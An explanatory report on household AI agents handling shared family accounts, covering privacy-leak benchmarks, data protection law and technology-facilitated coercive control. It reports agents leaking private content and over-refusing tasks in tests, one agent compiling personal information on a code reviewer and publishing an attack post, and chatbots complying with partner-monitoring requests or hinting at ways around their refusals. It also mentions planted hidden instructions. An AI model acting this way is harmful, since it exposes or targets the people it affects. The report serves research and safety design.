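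The theory describes each flow of information by five elements. The last, the terms of transmission, covers the conditions under which someone passes the information on, such as "in confidence". Here are three flows of the same letter:

| Element | Health insurer writes to Ben | Agent tells Ana | Agent sends it to the broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The health insurer | The agent | The agent |
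| Recipient | Ben | Ana | The home insurance broker |
| Subject | Ben | Ben | Ben |
| Type of information | Health | Health | Health |
| Terms of transmission | In confidence, to settle a claim | None that Ben agreed to | None that Ben agreed to |

The broker has no need for the letter, so the third flow is plainly wrong. The second is harder to judge because Ana can already open the mailbox. In some marriages either spouse opens anything that arrives, so the agent would be telling Ana something Ben expected her to read. In others, each spouse opens only mail addressed to them, so the agent would be breaking a rule that Ana follows.

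An agent can use contextual integrity to work out what it needs to find out, but it still has to learn the family's norms. People disagree about such norms even in offices, where job titles offer some guidance. When Gupta and colleagues asked IT professionals to check the labels in some of their scenarios, the reviewers agreed with 86.5% of the labels for whether a fact suited the task and 80.6% of the labels for who should be able to see it. People would probably agree less about the norms within a marriage.

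A family's norm can also be bad. If Ben insists on reading all of Ana's mail and she has given up objecting, that is the established practice in their home, but an agent shouldn't treat that as her consent.

### When both people already had access

Ana might say that the agent exposed nothing, because Ben gave his health insurer an address that she also reads, and she could have searched for "insurance" herself and seen the same subject lines. She is also right that the agent can't treat every email to Ben as off limits, because the home insurer may have sent the renewal notice only to him.

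But people don't read most of what they can open. Ana may have scrolled past the therapy letter for months because it had Ben's name on it. The agent opens the letter because it contains the word "insurance", and if the agent mentions it in a summary, Ana learns about the therapy without having chosen to look.

An agent can also infer things that no single email contains. Three appointment reminders, a pharmacy receipt and a note about sick leave might each mean little to Ana, but from all of them together she could infer that Ben is seriously ill. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated office, where an agenda mentioned "remediation actions" and departures from a procedure, and a manager could infer from this that he was the subject of a confidential audit.

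US law has recognised a similar difference between scattered records and a summary. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a person has a privacy interest in the FBI's compiled record of their arrests and convictions, even though the separate entries may be public in courthouses around the country. That case concerned government files, but the reasoning fits a mailbox holding 15 years of mail.

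Ana's access therefore justifies letting the agent search the mailbox, but not having it report everything it reads. Her argument also doesn't apply to the broker or the AI company, since neither had access before.

### How often agents leak in tests

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on requests much like Ana's. Its test, AgentCIBench, has 117 scenarios set in simulated personal apps, including a calendar, messages, a to-do list and a shop. Each scenario has a recipient, items the agent must include and items it must leave out.

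The scenarios cover three types of failure. In 75 of them, the request is vague and the agent may respond by sending everything. In 24, the agent may send someone content suitable only for a different recipient. In the other 18, unsuitable items sit next to the ones the agent needs, as when a private appointment appears beside a work meeting.

The 15 agents leaked something in an average of 67.9% of scenarios, and 12 of them leaked in more than half. In another test, agents operated the apps themselves. The user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send Nora a status update with what was left on a to-do list, and it sent her all 12 items, including ones about the vet and the plumber.

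An agent's usefulness was a poor predictor of whether it would leak private content. Among the agents that included everything required in more than 75% of scenarios, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 14.0% of the scenarios it attempted and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8% of all scenarios, but it refused 41.9% of them and leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted.

These figures are better for comparing agents with each other. They don't estimate how often an agent would leak in Ana's home, because the researchers used a search program that favoured scenarios in which other AI models completed the task and leaked.

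Newer models still leak in tests of this kind. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, WhatsApp, Booking and eight other services. It too selected for leaks, keeping only tasks on which an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol had leaked. The lowest leak rate was 32.5%, for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and the highest was 94.4%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The software around a model also affected the rate, and Claude Opus 5 leaked on 43.6% of tasks in another program, OpenClaw. A family agent may send similar messages every month, and repetition made a leak more likely. Over five runs of each task, the best agent leaked at least once on 46.0% of tasks.

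Agents protected some kinds of information much better than others:

| Type of information | Average share leaked |
|---|---|
| Personal preferences | 84.7% |
| Booking details | 76.5% |
| Social Security numbers | 29.4% |
| Credit card information | 17.1% |

This pattern is bad for families. Ana probably already knows Ben's card number, and he is more likely to want to hide a hotel booking or something he has been shopping for.

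The user may not notice a leak, because an agent can reveal private content while still doing what the user asked. Staab and colleagues gave agents 986 sequences of four to eight tasks involving mail, calendars and notes. Depending on the model, 85.6% to 92.3% of the leaks occurred when the agent had completed the user's request. In a smaller pilot, an agent sharing plans for a family reunion revealed relatives' health needs, a separation and a proposal.

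### Whether instructions help

Goel and Gurevych tried three sets of instructions on three of the models they tested. The first told the agent to read only what the task required. The second told it to check, among other things, whether each item was necessary and suited the recipient. The third told it to name the recipient, and what would be appropriate for that person, before writing. Each set reduced leakage from 51.7% of attempted scenarios to between 15.8% and 19.0%, and the agents also included the required information more often. A separate AI filter that removed private material from finished messages worked much less well, because it deleted so much that the share of messages containing all the required information fell from 63.3% to 22.5%.

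Staab and colleagues had much less success with an instruction to preserve the user's privacy. It changed the share of tasks without a leak by at most 3.2 points on the three models they tried, and Gemini 3.8 Flash got worse. The most likely explanation is that telling an agent to consider the recipient gives it something more specific to do than telling it to protect privacy. But the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so other explanations are possible.

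A more thorough method worked better. The agent planned first, noting where each piece of information came from, who would receive it and what that person could infer from it. This cut the number of tasks with a leak by 53% to 80%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash took almost four times as long. Some models also relied heavily on asking the user, which GPT-5.4 did on 89.4% of tasks.

Asking the user for permission works less well in a shared mailbox, because Ana can't consent for Ben, and asking her "May I include Ben's therapy letter?" reveals that the letter exists. The three tests would miss this disclosure because they count only what an agent sends to other people, not what its user learns. *PiSAs* tracks which users learn what, but only in workplaces.

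### What the agent should do with what it finds

By the time the agent has the renewal notice, it may have read all the other emails too. There is a reasonable case for telling Ana about them, because the agent is working for her and she might feel betrayed if she later learned that it knew about the law firm's letter and said nothing. US agency law generally expects human agents to pass on facts their principal would want to know, unless that would breach a stronger duty to someone else.

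One argument for the agent staying silent is that Ana asked only for a renewal notice. Ben may be planning to tell her about the therapy himself, and the agent would take that choice away from him by telling her first. The agent could also be wrong about what it has read, since the law firm may be drafting a will and the therapy may be for Mia, on Ben's insurance. And if agents volunteered whatever they came across, anyone who wanted to monitor a partner could do so by requesting harmless-looking errands.

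The better default is for the agent to tell Ana nothing about Ben's mail, because Ben can still tell her later, but she can't unlearn what the agent reveals. The same default should apply to hints and stored memories. If Ana asks whether the agent saw anything interesting, it shouldn't lie, but it can say that it doesn't report on other people's mail. It has to give this answer even when it found nothing, or Ana could infer from the answer that it had found something.

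The bracelet is a surprise, so the agent should normally say nothing about it. But home insurance policies often limit the cover for a single valuable item, so the bracelet may matter to the renewal. The agent can send Ana and Ben the same routine question separately, asking whether they want to add any valuables. Ben can then deal with the broker himself.

Home insurers don't need to know about Ben's therapy. For a joint travel policy, though, the insurer might ask about medical conditions, and leaving one out could invalidate a claim. In that case, the agent should ask Ben to answer the health questions himself and tell Ana only that he still has to complete his part of the form.

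**A lawyer's letter.** The agent should stop reading when it sees that a law firm is writing to Ben about something other than the renewal. If he is considering divorce, Ana has a lot at stake, but she is also the person he most needs to keep the letter from. The agent should show Ana a court notice addressed to both of them, though, because it is her mail too and she may have a deadline to meet.

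If the agent finds a safety recall for the family's boiler, it should tell everyone immediately, since a recall isn't private. The right response is much less clear if Ben has written to a friend that he wants to die, because telling someone might save his life, but he might also be quoting a song.

False alarms would be common even with a fairly accurate agent. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 emails point to real danger, and that the agent spots 9 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would then raise about 1,000 false alarms and 9 correct ones. That is a good reason not to alert the family to every worrying phrase, but it doesn't justify ignoring a recent message that describes a specific plan, because a mistaken alert does far less harm than a death.

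The agent could begin by contacting Ben privately and offering him a crisis line. If the danger looks immediate, it should tell someone who can help, who may well be Ana. Before telling her, it has to consider whether she could be the source of the danger. If Ben's message says that he is afraid of her, telling her what he wrote could put him at greater risk. An agent that kept quiet about a suicide note would lose no marks on the privacy tests above, because they don't measure this kind of judgment.

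Ben should also find out that the agent opened his mail, so he can move his medical letters to an address of his own. The notice should go to his phone, because Ana would see it in the shared mailbox. It needs to include only how many of his emails the agent opened and when.

### Data protection law and the household exemption

If Ben objects, he has little claim against Ana under US law on stored messages, because she has permission to open the mailbox. He also has little claim under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which exempts purely personal or household activity. But the EU's Court of Justice has read this exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the court ruled that it didn't cover a Swedish church volunteer who wrote about her fellow volunteers on a public website. In *Ryneš* (2014), the court ruled that it didn't cover a Czech homeowner whose security camera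 also filmed the street. Both rulings came under the GDPR's predecessor, which had the same exemption. The exemption probably still covers Ana when she searches the family mailbox and writes to her own broker, but her case for it would be weaker if the policy were for a business she runs.

The company that provides the agent isn't exempt, because the GDPR's introductory text says the law still applies to companies that supply the means for household processing. The company therefore has legal duties concerning Ben's data, even though he has never used its product. The broker, as a business, is also responsible for how it handles anything the agent sends it by mistake.

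The AI company's duties depend on what it does with the emails. If it only carries out Ana's instructions, it is probably what the GDPR calls a processor, which must keep the data secure and not use it for other purposes. If it uses the text for its own purposes, such as training a model, it becomes a controller and needs its own legal grounds. The rules for health data are stricter. Explicit consent is one permitted ground, but Ben hasn't given it and Ana can't give it for him. It isn't clear which of the other grounds would cover a therapy letter that an agent opened by accident.

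Ben has the right to ask a controller for a copy of his data and, in many cases, to have it deleted. These rights are hard to use here. The company has stored the letter under Ana's account and may be unable to link it to him, and a copy of the conversation could reveal Ana's private information. Ben also has to know that the agent read his mail, but only Ana can open the history that records this.

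## How are shared accounts used to control partners and relatives?

One family member can use a shared account to control another. eSafety's *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* (2026), a briefing from Australia's online safety regulator, describes coercive control as an ongoing pattern of abuse that makes the victim afraid and denies them independence. Technology-facilitated abuse is the use of devices, accounts or online services to monitor, harass, isolate or control someone. It includes coercive control by digital means as well as one-off acts, such as a threatening message from a stranger.

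It matters whether an act is part of a pattern, because each act can look ordinary on its own. Few people would call it abuse if Ana checked Ben's location one evening because he was late. But she is controlling him if she checks it every hour, makes him explain each stop and cuts off his phone when she dislikes the answer. An agent that handles each request separately would have only a single location check to judge from, which can look the same in both cases.

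### Why ordinary access checks fail

Providers design most account security to keep strangers out, which does little against someone who lives with the victim. Freed, Palmer and colleagues, in *A Stalker’s Paradise* (2018), held 11 focus groups with 39 survivors of partner abuse in New York City and interviewed 50 professionals who work with survivors, including social workers, lawyers and police officers. These 89 people described several ways in which abusers got access:

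| What the provider relies on | Why an abusive partner may pass | Participants who described it |
|---|---|---|
| The name on the account | They control an account the victim uses, often through a family phone plan | 27 |
| Ownership of the device | They bought the victim's phone | 20 |
| The password | The victim shared it while the relationship was good | 28 |
| The password or the answers to security questions | They know enough about the victim to guess them | 26, for all "hacking" of accounts |
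| An unlocked device | They live with the victim and can pick it up | At least 16 |

These numbers show that each route is familiar to people who deal with abuse. They don't measure how often abusers use it, because one social worker may be describing dozens of clients. All the survivors were women, nearly all had left the abuser, and the researchers recruited them through centres that help victims.

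Abusers also forced victims to hand over passwords, with threats such as "give me your password or get out of my house". Stronger passwords and fingerprint checks don't help someone in that position. A fingerprint check protects Ana if Ben borrows her phone, but not if he makes her touch the sensor.

Freed and colleagues call this kind of abuser a "UI-bound adversary", where UI stands for user interface. The abuser signs in and uses only the functions that the ordinary screens offer, which takes little technical skill. Fifteen participants suspected that an abuser had put spyware on a phone, but the researchers heard of only three confirmed cases.

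Going through a partner's mail by hand takes time, which is one of the few limits on such a person. An agent could remove that limit by doing it faster. This is an inference, because the study predates today's agents.

The study also gives a reason for agents to be careful with requests to delete files. Nine survivors said their abuser had found and deleted evidence of the abuse. One had kept a journal of it on her device. Her abuser said he needed to update the device, forced her to give him the password and erased the journal. If someone kept such a record on a family's shared drive, an agent asked to "clear space" could delete it, whether or not the person asking knew it was there.

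In *Intimate Partner Violence Digital Considerations*, Celi, Guerra and Knodel (2025) write that an abusive partner may have access to some or all of the victim's devices, home network, accounts, identity information and means of signing in, including fingerprints, login codes and account recovery procedures. They rank this attacker among the strongest because such access takes little money or computing power. They don't assume that the abuser can break into a company's systems, so the danger comes from what the company lets a signed-in user do.

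Their document is a draft from a research group on human rights and internet protocols, not an adopted standard, and it expired on 7 May 2026. Its description of the attacker closely matches what Freed and colleagues heard from survivors, but it draws on that team's work, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### What abusive partners say

Most research on this subject relies on victims and the people who help them. *Abusive Partner Perspectives on Technology Abuse* (Bellini, 2024) instead combined seven projects involving 152 abusive partners attending programmes meant to change their behaviour. They most often admitted to sending hurtful or threatening messages (56), followed by destroying devices (43) and monitoring (27).

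Several people described monitoring as a practical solution or a form of care. One man had been phoning his wife to find out where she was, and she hung up on him. "I just put the family on a location sharing app and problem solved," he said. Another kept his children off social media because he feared online predators, then applied the same restriction to his partner, saying he had to protect his family.

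An agent that received either man's request would have trouble telling it from a worried parent's, because the app and the stated reason are the same. A mention of safety is therefore weak evidence that a request is harmless, but it isn't evidence of abuse either, since most parents who say they are worried probably are.

The counts probably understate the abuse. One man said he had destroyed his ex-partner's laptop once, then admitted in a later session to destroying several. People in these programmes have reasons to look reformed, and none of the seven projects set out to measure abuse through technology. Monitoring may be the most understated of the three because, unlike someone who receives a threat, a victim may never discover the tracking and so can't contradict an abuser who leaves it out.

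### How common it is

Powell, Flynn and Hindes (2022), in *Technology-facilitated abuse*, reported on a survey of 4,562 adults chosen to represent Australia's population. According to eSafety, which cites a later analysis of the same survey, 51% had ever experienced technology-facilitated abuse. Of those, 37% said it happened in a relationship with a current or former partner. Multiplying the two gives about 19% of all adults.

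The 19% counts adults who reported even one incident, so it doesn't measure how many have lived under coercive control. It could also miss people who didn't recognise that they were being controlled. eSafety says existing surveys tend to ask about single incidents and so miss the pattern, and it thinks coercive control through technology is probably more common than reported. These figures don't show how much of the abuse involved a shared account.

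Sharing an account is a poor warning sign of control. Most people in the survey by Park and colleagues shared at least one account with their partner, so an agent that treated sharing as suspicious would flag most couples.

Researchers disagree about how far this abuse is a problem of men abusing women. Powell and Flynn, in *Technology-Facilitated Abuse Victimization* (2023), found no clear gender difference in whether people had ever experienced it. Among those who had, women's experiences were worse on several measures, according to a fact sheet from ANROWS (2022), the Australian research organisation that published the survey:

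| Among people who had experienced such abuse | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| A partner or former partner was responsible | 40% | 32% |
| The same person abused them repeatedly | 31% | 19% |
| The abuser tried to control them in other ways too | 33% | 25% |
| They felt afraid for their safety | 26% | 13% |
| The abuse was sexual or involved intimate images | 29% | 19% |

This survey can be used to argue that men and women suffer equally, if you count incidents, or that women suffer more, if you count fear and repetition. The second argument is stronger for coercive control, because fear and repetition are part of what the term means. But a quarter of the male victims said that the abuser also tried to control them in other ways, so an agent shouldn't assume from someone's gender that they are the victim or the abuser. Studies of people who seek help can't settle the question. Freed and colleagues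 had no male survivors in their sample, which reflects who uses those centres more than who suffers abuse.

Refuge (2025), the UK's largest specialist domestic abuse charity, reported that referrals to its technology-facilitated and economic abuse team rose by 62% in the first nine months of 2025. The full-year total was 829, up from 512 in 2024, according to The Independent's *Abuse involving smartwatches and rings rising at ‘alarming’ rate, charity warns*. Refuge counted 967 referrals in the 12 months to March 2026, up from 542 a year earlier. That period overlaps with 2025, so the totals can't be added together.

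Abuse may well be growing this fast, but referrals would also rise if more victims recognised what was happening, or if more police officers and social workers knew about the team. The totals also include economic abuse and leave out the many victims who never contact a charity. Individual cases show more clearly how a linked account can expose someone. Refuge describes a woman who fled her home and left her smartwatch behind. Her abuser then used linked cloud accounts to locate her emergency accommodation.

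### Control through money

Abusers can also use household accounts to control what a partner spends or to leave them in debt. *Paying the Price* (Bellini, 2023) draws on the records of 158 survivors who had described financial abuse to a New York clinic for victims of technology abuse, and on interviews with 16 professionals who advise people on money. Because the records came from a keyword search and most of the survivors were women who had already left, the study shows what forms this abuse takes but not how common each one is.

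Some abusers kept every account in their own name. "I was invisible to the banks and utility providers," one survivor said. Others paid their partner an allowance, or let her use a credit account but kept threatening to remove her from it. In other cases, the survivor held the account and had added her partner as an authorised user, often because he asked, and she was legally responsible for whatever he spent.

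The name on an account doesn't show who has power in the household. An agent that always obeyed the account holder would help an abuser who keeps everything in his own name, while an agent that let any authorised user spend freely would help an abuser who runs up debts in his partner's name.

A purchase can be hard to dispute because it looks normal to outsiders. One survivor complained about furniture that someone had bought through her shopping account, and the company told her the order looked fine.

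Coerced debt is debt that an abusive partner creates in the other person's name through fraud, coercion or manipulation. For *Describing Coerced Debt in Abusive Marriages* (2026), Littwin, Adams and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 187 women who had recently divorced an abusive husband, and examined their 2,833 credit accounts. Of these women, 116 (62%) had coerced debt. They had 4.4 such debts on average, and one woman had 24. Together they owed more than $12.5 million, an average of about $108,000 each. The debts included mortgages, so a few very large ones may account for much of that average. Because all the women had left abusive marriages, the 62% rate does not apply to marriages in general.

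Coercion was much more common than fraud in these debts, so better identity checks are unlikely to solve the problem. A fingerprint check might catch a husband who poses as his wife to apply for a loan, but she will pass it if she applies herself because she is afraid of him.

Someone who is present can sometimes tell that something is wrong, but may not act. One woman told Refuge that her partner had arranged finance for a car worth more than £100,000 and said all she had to do was sign. She told the sales staff she was reluctant, and they saw the couple arguing, but the agreement still went ahead in her name. An agent filling in the same application online would normally have even less evidence of coercion. The purchases might not reveal the abuse either, since Littwin and colleagues found that coerced debt also paid for basic necessities and transport.

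### Control by other relatives

Nearly all of this research is about couples. Celi and colleagues acknowledge that any member of a household can commit this kind of abuse, but they exclude the abuse of children and older people from their analysis. eSafety mentions in a note that coercive control can happen outside intimate relationships. In the Australian survey, the victims who didn't name a partner may include people abused by relatives, but also by strangers or colleagues.

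In England and Wales, the Serious Crime Act 2015 made controlling or coercive behaviour a crime in family relationships as well as intimate ones. The offence doesn't apply to a parent's treatment of a child under 16, which other laws cover.

Some of the methods would work just as well between relatives. A case worker told Freed and colleagues about victims who stayed on an abuser's phone plan because they couldn't afford another phone and their families knew only that number. Tomas's phone is similarly on Ana's plan, and if she threatened to cut it off whenever he questioned how she spent his money, he might give in for the same reasons. He may also need her help to sign in to his own accounts, which would make it harder for him to notice or stop financial exploitation.

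Control is harder to tell from care when children are involved, because parents have a legitimate say over a child's phone that they don't have over another adult's, and abusers can exploit this. Freed and colleagues heard of at least ten cases in which an abuser gave a phone or other device to a child he shared with the survivor. A social worker said that abusers who had separated from their partners used such phones to find out what was happening in the other home. The other parent may have no right to take the phone away, because the abuser is legally entitled to contact the child. If Ana and Ben separated, Ben might ask where Mia's phone is in order to find Ana.

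## How should an agent respond when a request may serve such control?

An agent usually can't tell an abuser's request from a worried relative's, so it will make fewer dangerous mistakes if its rules don't depend on guessing the motive. The most useful rule is to refuse to monitor any adult secretly, whoever asks. Research on chatbots supports this caution, though nearly all of it tests what chatbots write rather than what an agent does in someone's accounts.

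### What an agent could add

An agent could read Ana's mail faster than Ben could, and it could also send him a nightly summary of whom she wrote to, where she went and what she spent.

These uses are forecasts. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a UK report on chatbots and violence against women and girls, warns that agents could gather information about a target and run a stalking campaign without a human command for each step. Its example of an agent acting this way comes from software development, where an agent searched the web for personal information about a volunteer who had rejected its code, then published a post attacking him.

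By contrast, people have already used chatbots to abuse others. McGlynn and colleagues describe a stalker convicted in the US who had set up chatbots that posed as the victim and invited strangers to her home. When investigators tested xAI's chatbot Grok by asking how to stalk a university classmate, it searched sports schedules and social media profiles to make its plan more specific. An agent with access to the family's accounts would have much better information.

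An agent's summary may also sound impartial. If Ben accuses Ana of hiding something, she can argue with him, but an AI "analysis" of her messages that agrees with him lets him present his suspicion as a finding. In *Chapter One*, a survivor, jessmaeve, describes a partner who used AI analysis and transcripts this way, though this is a single unverified account. McGlynn and colleagues also cite Futurism's reporting on at least ten cases in which chatbots reinforced a user's fixation on another person, sometimes by telling a would-be stalker that the target had wronged them.

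*Anticipating and Responding to Emerging Forms of Technology-facilitated Gender-Based Violence* (Kim, 2026) summarises an experiment that tested several such uses on commercial AI products. The researchers wrote four scenarios, including harassment, producing material to make a partner doubt her own judgement, and planting hidden instructions that bias an AI system's answers. Some products complied after several turns of conversation, gave hints for getting around their own refusals, or made the harm worse with each revision. The scenarios were speculative, so they don't show how many abusers do these things. Planted instructions are a particular worry for a shared household agent because Ben could store one that affects every answer Ana gets.

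### Requests from abusers

AI systems may be less careful when the target is the user's partner. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) tested six systems with 1,600 requests each for messages justifying digital abuse, such as tracking someone without her consent. Four systems, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat, refused fewer than 1% of the requests. ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.6%.

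The researchers then sent 300 pairs of requests that differed only in how they described the victim. ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often when she was a wife or partner as when she was a stranger or acquaintance, and Claude 10.8 times as often. The pairs overrepresented the kinds of request that had succeeded earlier, so these ratios describe difficult cases, not everyday use. Monitoring accounted for 37 of Claude's 54 failures in the first test.

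All six systems could refuse. Nearly every request failed when the researchers put a short note before it saying they were assessing it under an EU directive on violence against women. When the researchers objected afterwards, the systems agreed that their answers were harmful, but at least 96% of the same requests succeeded again in new conversations. A company that makes a family agent should therefore put the rule in the agent's permanent instructions, so that it applies before anyone makes a request. The study has not yet passed peer review, and it tested models from 2025.

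Chatbots built for abuse survivors can also help abusers. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two chatbots for survivors, Ruth and Aimee, on questions from research papers and online forums. Some of the questions seemed to come from abusers. Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of these questions, and all four systems gave answers that could help an abuser.

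### Requests from victims

A victim may ask for something that serves the abuser. *Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) uses a message from a woman whose boyfriend wants to track her phone. She has refused, and now asks for help writing a letter that apologises and takes all the blame. The study scored 3,528 replies from seven AI systems to versions of this message in nine languages.

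GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to write the letter in every language. The other five systems were inconsistent, so the share of outright refusals across all seven ranged from 43% in Chinese to 83% in Hebrew, with 79% in English. DeepSeek's model refused in 84% of English conversations and 2% of Chinese ones. A shortage of training text doesn't explain these differences, since Chinese has plenty, and the systems refused more often in Catalan than in Spanish. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral may have had less safety training in their developers' own languages, but the study can't confirm this.

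In some languages, the systems' replies depended on the boyfriend's excuse. The five inconsistent systems identified the tracking as control in 83% of Hindi replies when he said he wanted to keep her safe, but in only 40% when he said an ex had cheated on him. An agent that weighs a user's reasons may therefore recognize control when given one excuse and miss it when given another.

Refusing the letter is a sensible test for a chatbot, but always refusing such requests would be risky for an agent that controls the user's phone. Suppose Ana asks it to turn on location sharing because Ben is threatening her. If the agent refuses, she may have to face him that evening with the setting still off. The agent should tell her what Ben will be able to see, say that she isn't to blame, and offer help. If she still wants to share her location, the agent should turn sharing on, because it is her location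 and she knows Ben better than the agent does. Chang and colleagues would also leave such decisions to the woman, though they rate outright refusal of the letter as the best response. They didn't consult survivors, who might have disagreed.

Even direct requests for protection often get poor answers. In a study by Prakash and colleagues, experts rated 268 answers to survivors' questions and found 86% of them inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some respect. The most common safety failures were not warning survivors to avoid tipping off the abuser (88 times) and not warning them that changes could make the abuse worse (80 times). In 11 cases, a chatbot recommended changing passwords on shared accounts, even though the abuser may control those accounts.

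Survivors may not be able to tell which answers are unsafe. The researchers asked 114 survivors to rate answers. Aimee's inspired the most confidence, although the experts had judged 74% of its answers unsafe, the highest share of the four. One survivor did notice a danger in the advice to get her own phone plan: "it could lead to an argument as to WHY I want to do it".

Newer models had similar problems. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two support chatbots, Ruth and HopeChat, in September 2025. Each answered 50 questions drawn from a decade of posts on a Reddit forum about stalking. Of the 250 answers, 49 (19.6%) contained advice that could increase the danger or destroy evidence. Much of it was ordinary security advice, such as resetting a device, given without asking whether the abuser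 would notice. The rates for relevant web pages and Reddit threads were 17.3% and 13.3%, so the problem isn't unique to chatbots, though the samples differ too much to rank the three sources.

All these tests used chat, and most examined a single reply. A survivor who reads bad advice still has a chance to reconsider before she follows it. An agent that resets her phone as soon as she asks for help with spyware takes that chance away. But an agent can look up facts that a chatbot has to guess, such as which devices are signed in to her account. The tests don't show which effect matters more.

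### Why detecting abuse isn't enough

An agent could try to identify abusive requests and refuse only those. Suppose, with invented rates, that people make 1,000 requests to see a partner's messages or location, and 50 of them are abusive. A detector catches 80% of the abusive requests and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

| | Abusive | Not abusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
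| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags (about 30%) are correct, and the agent misses 10 abusive requests. If the agent accused everyone it flagged, it would accuse more than twice as many innocent people as abusers.

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common abusive requests are. It would be about 7% if 10 of the 1,000 requests were abusive, and 41% if 80 were. No one knows the real rate for household agents. The forum data that Tabassum and colleagues collected contained 242 questions with abusive intent and 2,797 from victims, so about 8% were abusive. But people who post on a stalking forum aren't typical of people who ask an agent where their partner is.

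A real detector might well do worse than the invented one. *ConVAWG* (2026), which generates artificial conversations for research on such abuse, notes that abuse between partners rarely shows only in isolated toxic sentences, and that real conversations are hard to obtain. McGlynn and colleagues add that filters usually check one message at a time, so they miss a harmful plan split into harmless-looking steps.

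Ben can also reword a request after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of getting past the detector, he would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries.

An agent with a longer memory could notice that Ben had checked Ana's location 30 times in a week, which would be much better evidence of control than any single request. But the agent would have to keep a detailed record of the couple's relationship, which Ben might be able to read. A frightened woman who keeps checking whether her husband is on his way home could also produce the same pattern.

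A flag is therefore a reason for the agent to slow down or ask a question, but not to accuse anyone or report them.

### Whom should the agent tell?

Secret monitoring fails if the person being monitored finds out. An agent could prevent much of it by telling every co-user about everything it does. If Ben had the agent set up forwarding on Ana's mailbox, she would learn of it the same day.

The same rule could put Ana in danger if she were preparing to leave. Ben would get a notice when she copied her passport to a new account, saved copies of his threats or looked for a flat. Prakash and colleagues warn that abusers who lose access may escalate the abuse or delete evidence. If the agent notified nobody, Ana could prepare safely, but Ben could also read her mail without her knowing.

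A better rule is for the agent to notify people when it gives their information to someone else. The agent would then tell Ana about the forwarding but wouldn't tell Ben about her passport. She could also copy statements from a joint bank account without the agent notifying him, because they are her records too.

Shared mailboxes make this rule harder to apply. An agent that opens Ben's mail while working for Ana should normally tell him how many of his emails it opened. But if Ana is searching the mailbox for evidence of abuse, that notice could make him ask what she was looking for. Sending a total at the same time every week, without naming the task, would reveal less. The agent should also tell Ana about the notice before it starts searching, so she can search by hand or get advice first.

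Notices can also reach the wrong person. If Ben checks Ana's phone every evening, he may read the warning about his monitoring before she does. If they share a login to the agent, he may find her questions about leaving in the chat history, even if the agent never sends him anything. When someone raises a subject like this, the agent should say early that other people who use the account may be able to read the conversation.

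It is less clear whether the agent should tell Ana about a request it refused. She might badly want to know that Ben tried to read her messages, but he might punish her if he learned the agent had told her. A specialist who knew the couple could judge that risk better than an agent.

### Refusing secret monitoring

The agent should refuse to read another adult's private messages, forward their mail or track their location unless that person knows and agrees. This should apply to everyone who asks, including the account holder and someone who says they are a victim. The agent then doesn't have to detect abuse or guess which partner is the abuser.

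Most people with an innocent reason can ask openly. If Ben is late and Ana is worried, the agent can call him or send him a request to share his location. If he has already agreed to share it with her, the agent can look it up. If he doesn't answer and she fears he has had an accident, it can help her contact the police.

The rule can harm victims. A woman who has left her husband may want to read his messages to find out whether he knows her new address, and she may be right to be afraid. The agent would refuse her as well. It could still help her save the threats he has sent her and check whether he has access to her accounts, but it might miss a warning that only his messages contained. An exception for victims would be hard to limit because an abuser can claim to be one.

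The rule also fails when the victim agrees under threat. If Ben makes Ana approve location sharing, his later requests aren't secret, and the agent can't tell that they are against her wishes. The agent can reduce the harm by letting Ana review her sharing settings privately and by not treating one approval as permission for everything else.

Ben might switch to a less careful system, since four of the six systems that Lyu and colleagues tested hardly ever refused. One company's refusal therefore can't stop him, but it makes him do more of the work himself. The agent should keep the refusal short and state the rule without suggesting what he could change to get a different answer.

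### Protecting one's own information

An agent should be much more willing to help people protect their own information than to help them access someone else's. If Ana wants to see which devices are signed in to her email, change its password or stop sharing her location, the agent should help without asking Ben or requiring her to prove abuse.

Ben could use the same language, claiming the family drive is his because he set it up and asking the agent to "secure" it by locking Ana out. Or he could pick up her unlocked phone, pose as her, and remove her devices from her account. The agent should ask for strong proof of identity before it changes who can get into an account. On anything shared, it should let people copy their own records but not lock others out or delete possible evidence.

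Software can also be hard to classify as protective or controlling. Prakash and colleagues point out that stalkerware, which secretly monitors a phone, can do much the same things as parental control apps. They found that AI models often treat the apps as legitimate because app stores allow them. An agent asked to install such an app should find out whose phone it is for and whether that person knows. If the phone belongs to another adult who doesn't know, the agent should refuse, whatever the app's description says.

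Advice meant for victims can also help abusers. Emma Pickering of Refuge told McGlynn and colleagues that chatbots that refuse a direct question about stalking may still reveal useful tactics when they answer as if the user were a victim. An agent can partly avoid this by checking Ana's settings instead of giving her a general list of what stalkers do. If it finds an unfamiliar tablet signed in to her account, it can tell her so, which is more useful to her than the list and teaches an abuser less.

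### Warning before a visible change

Before taking a protective step, the agent should tell Ana what Ben is likely to notice. A new password may sign him out of her mailbox, and her location will disappear from his map when she stops sharing it. She can then choose to wait, save evidence first or leave things as they are.

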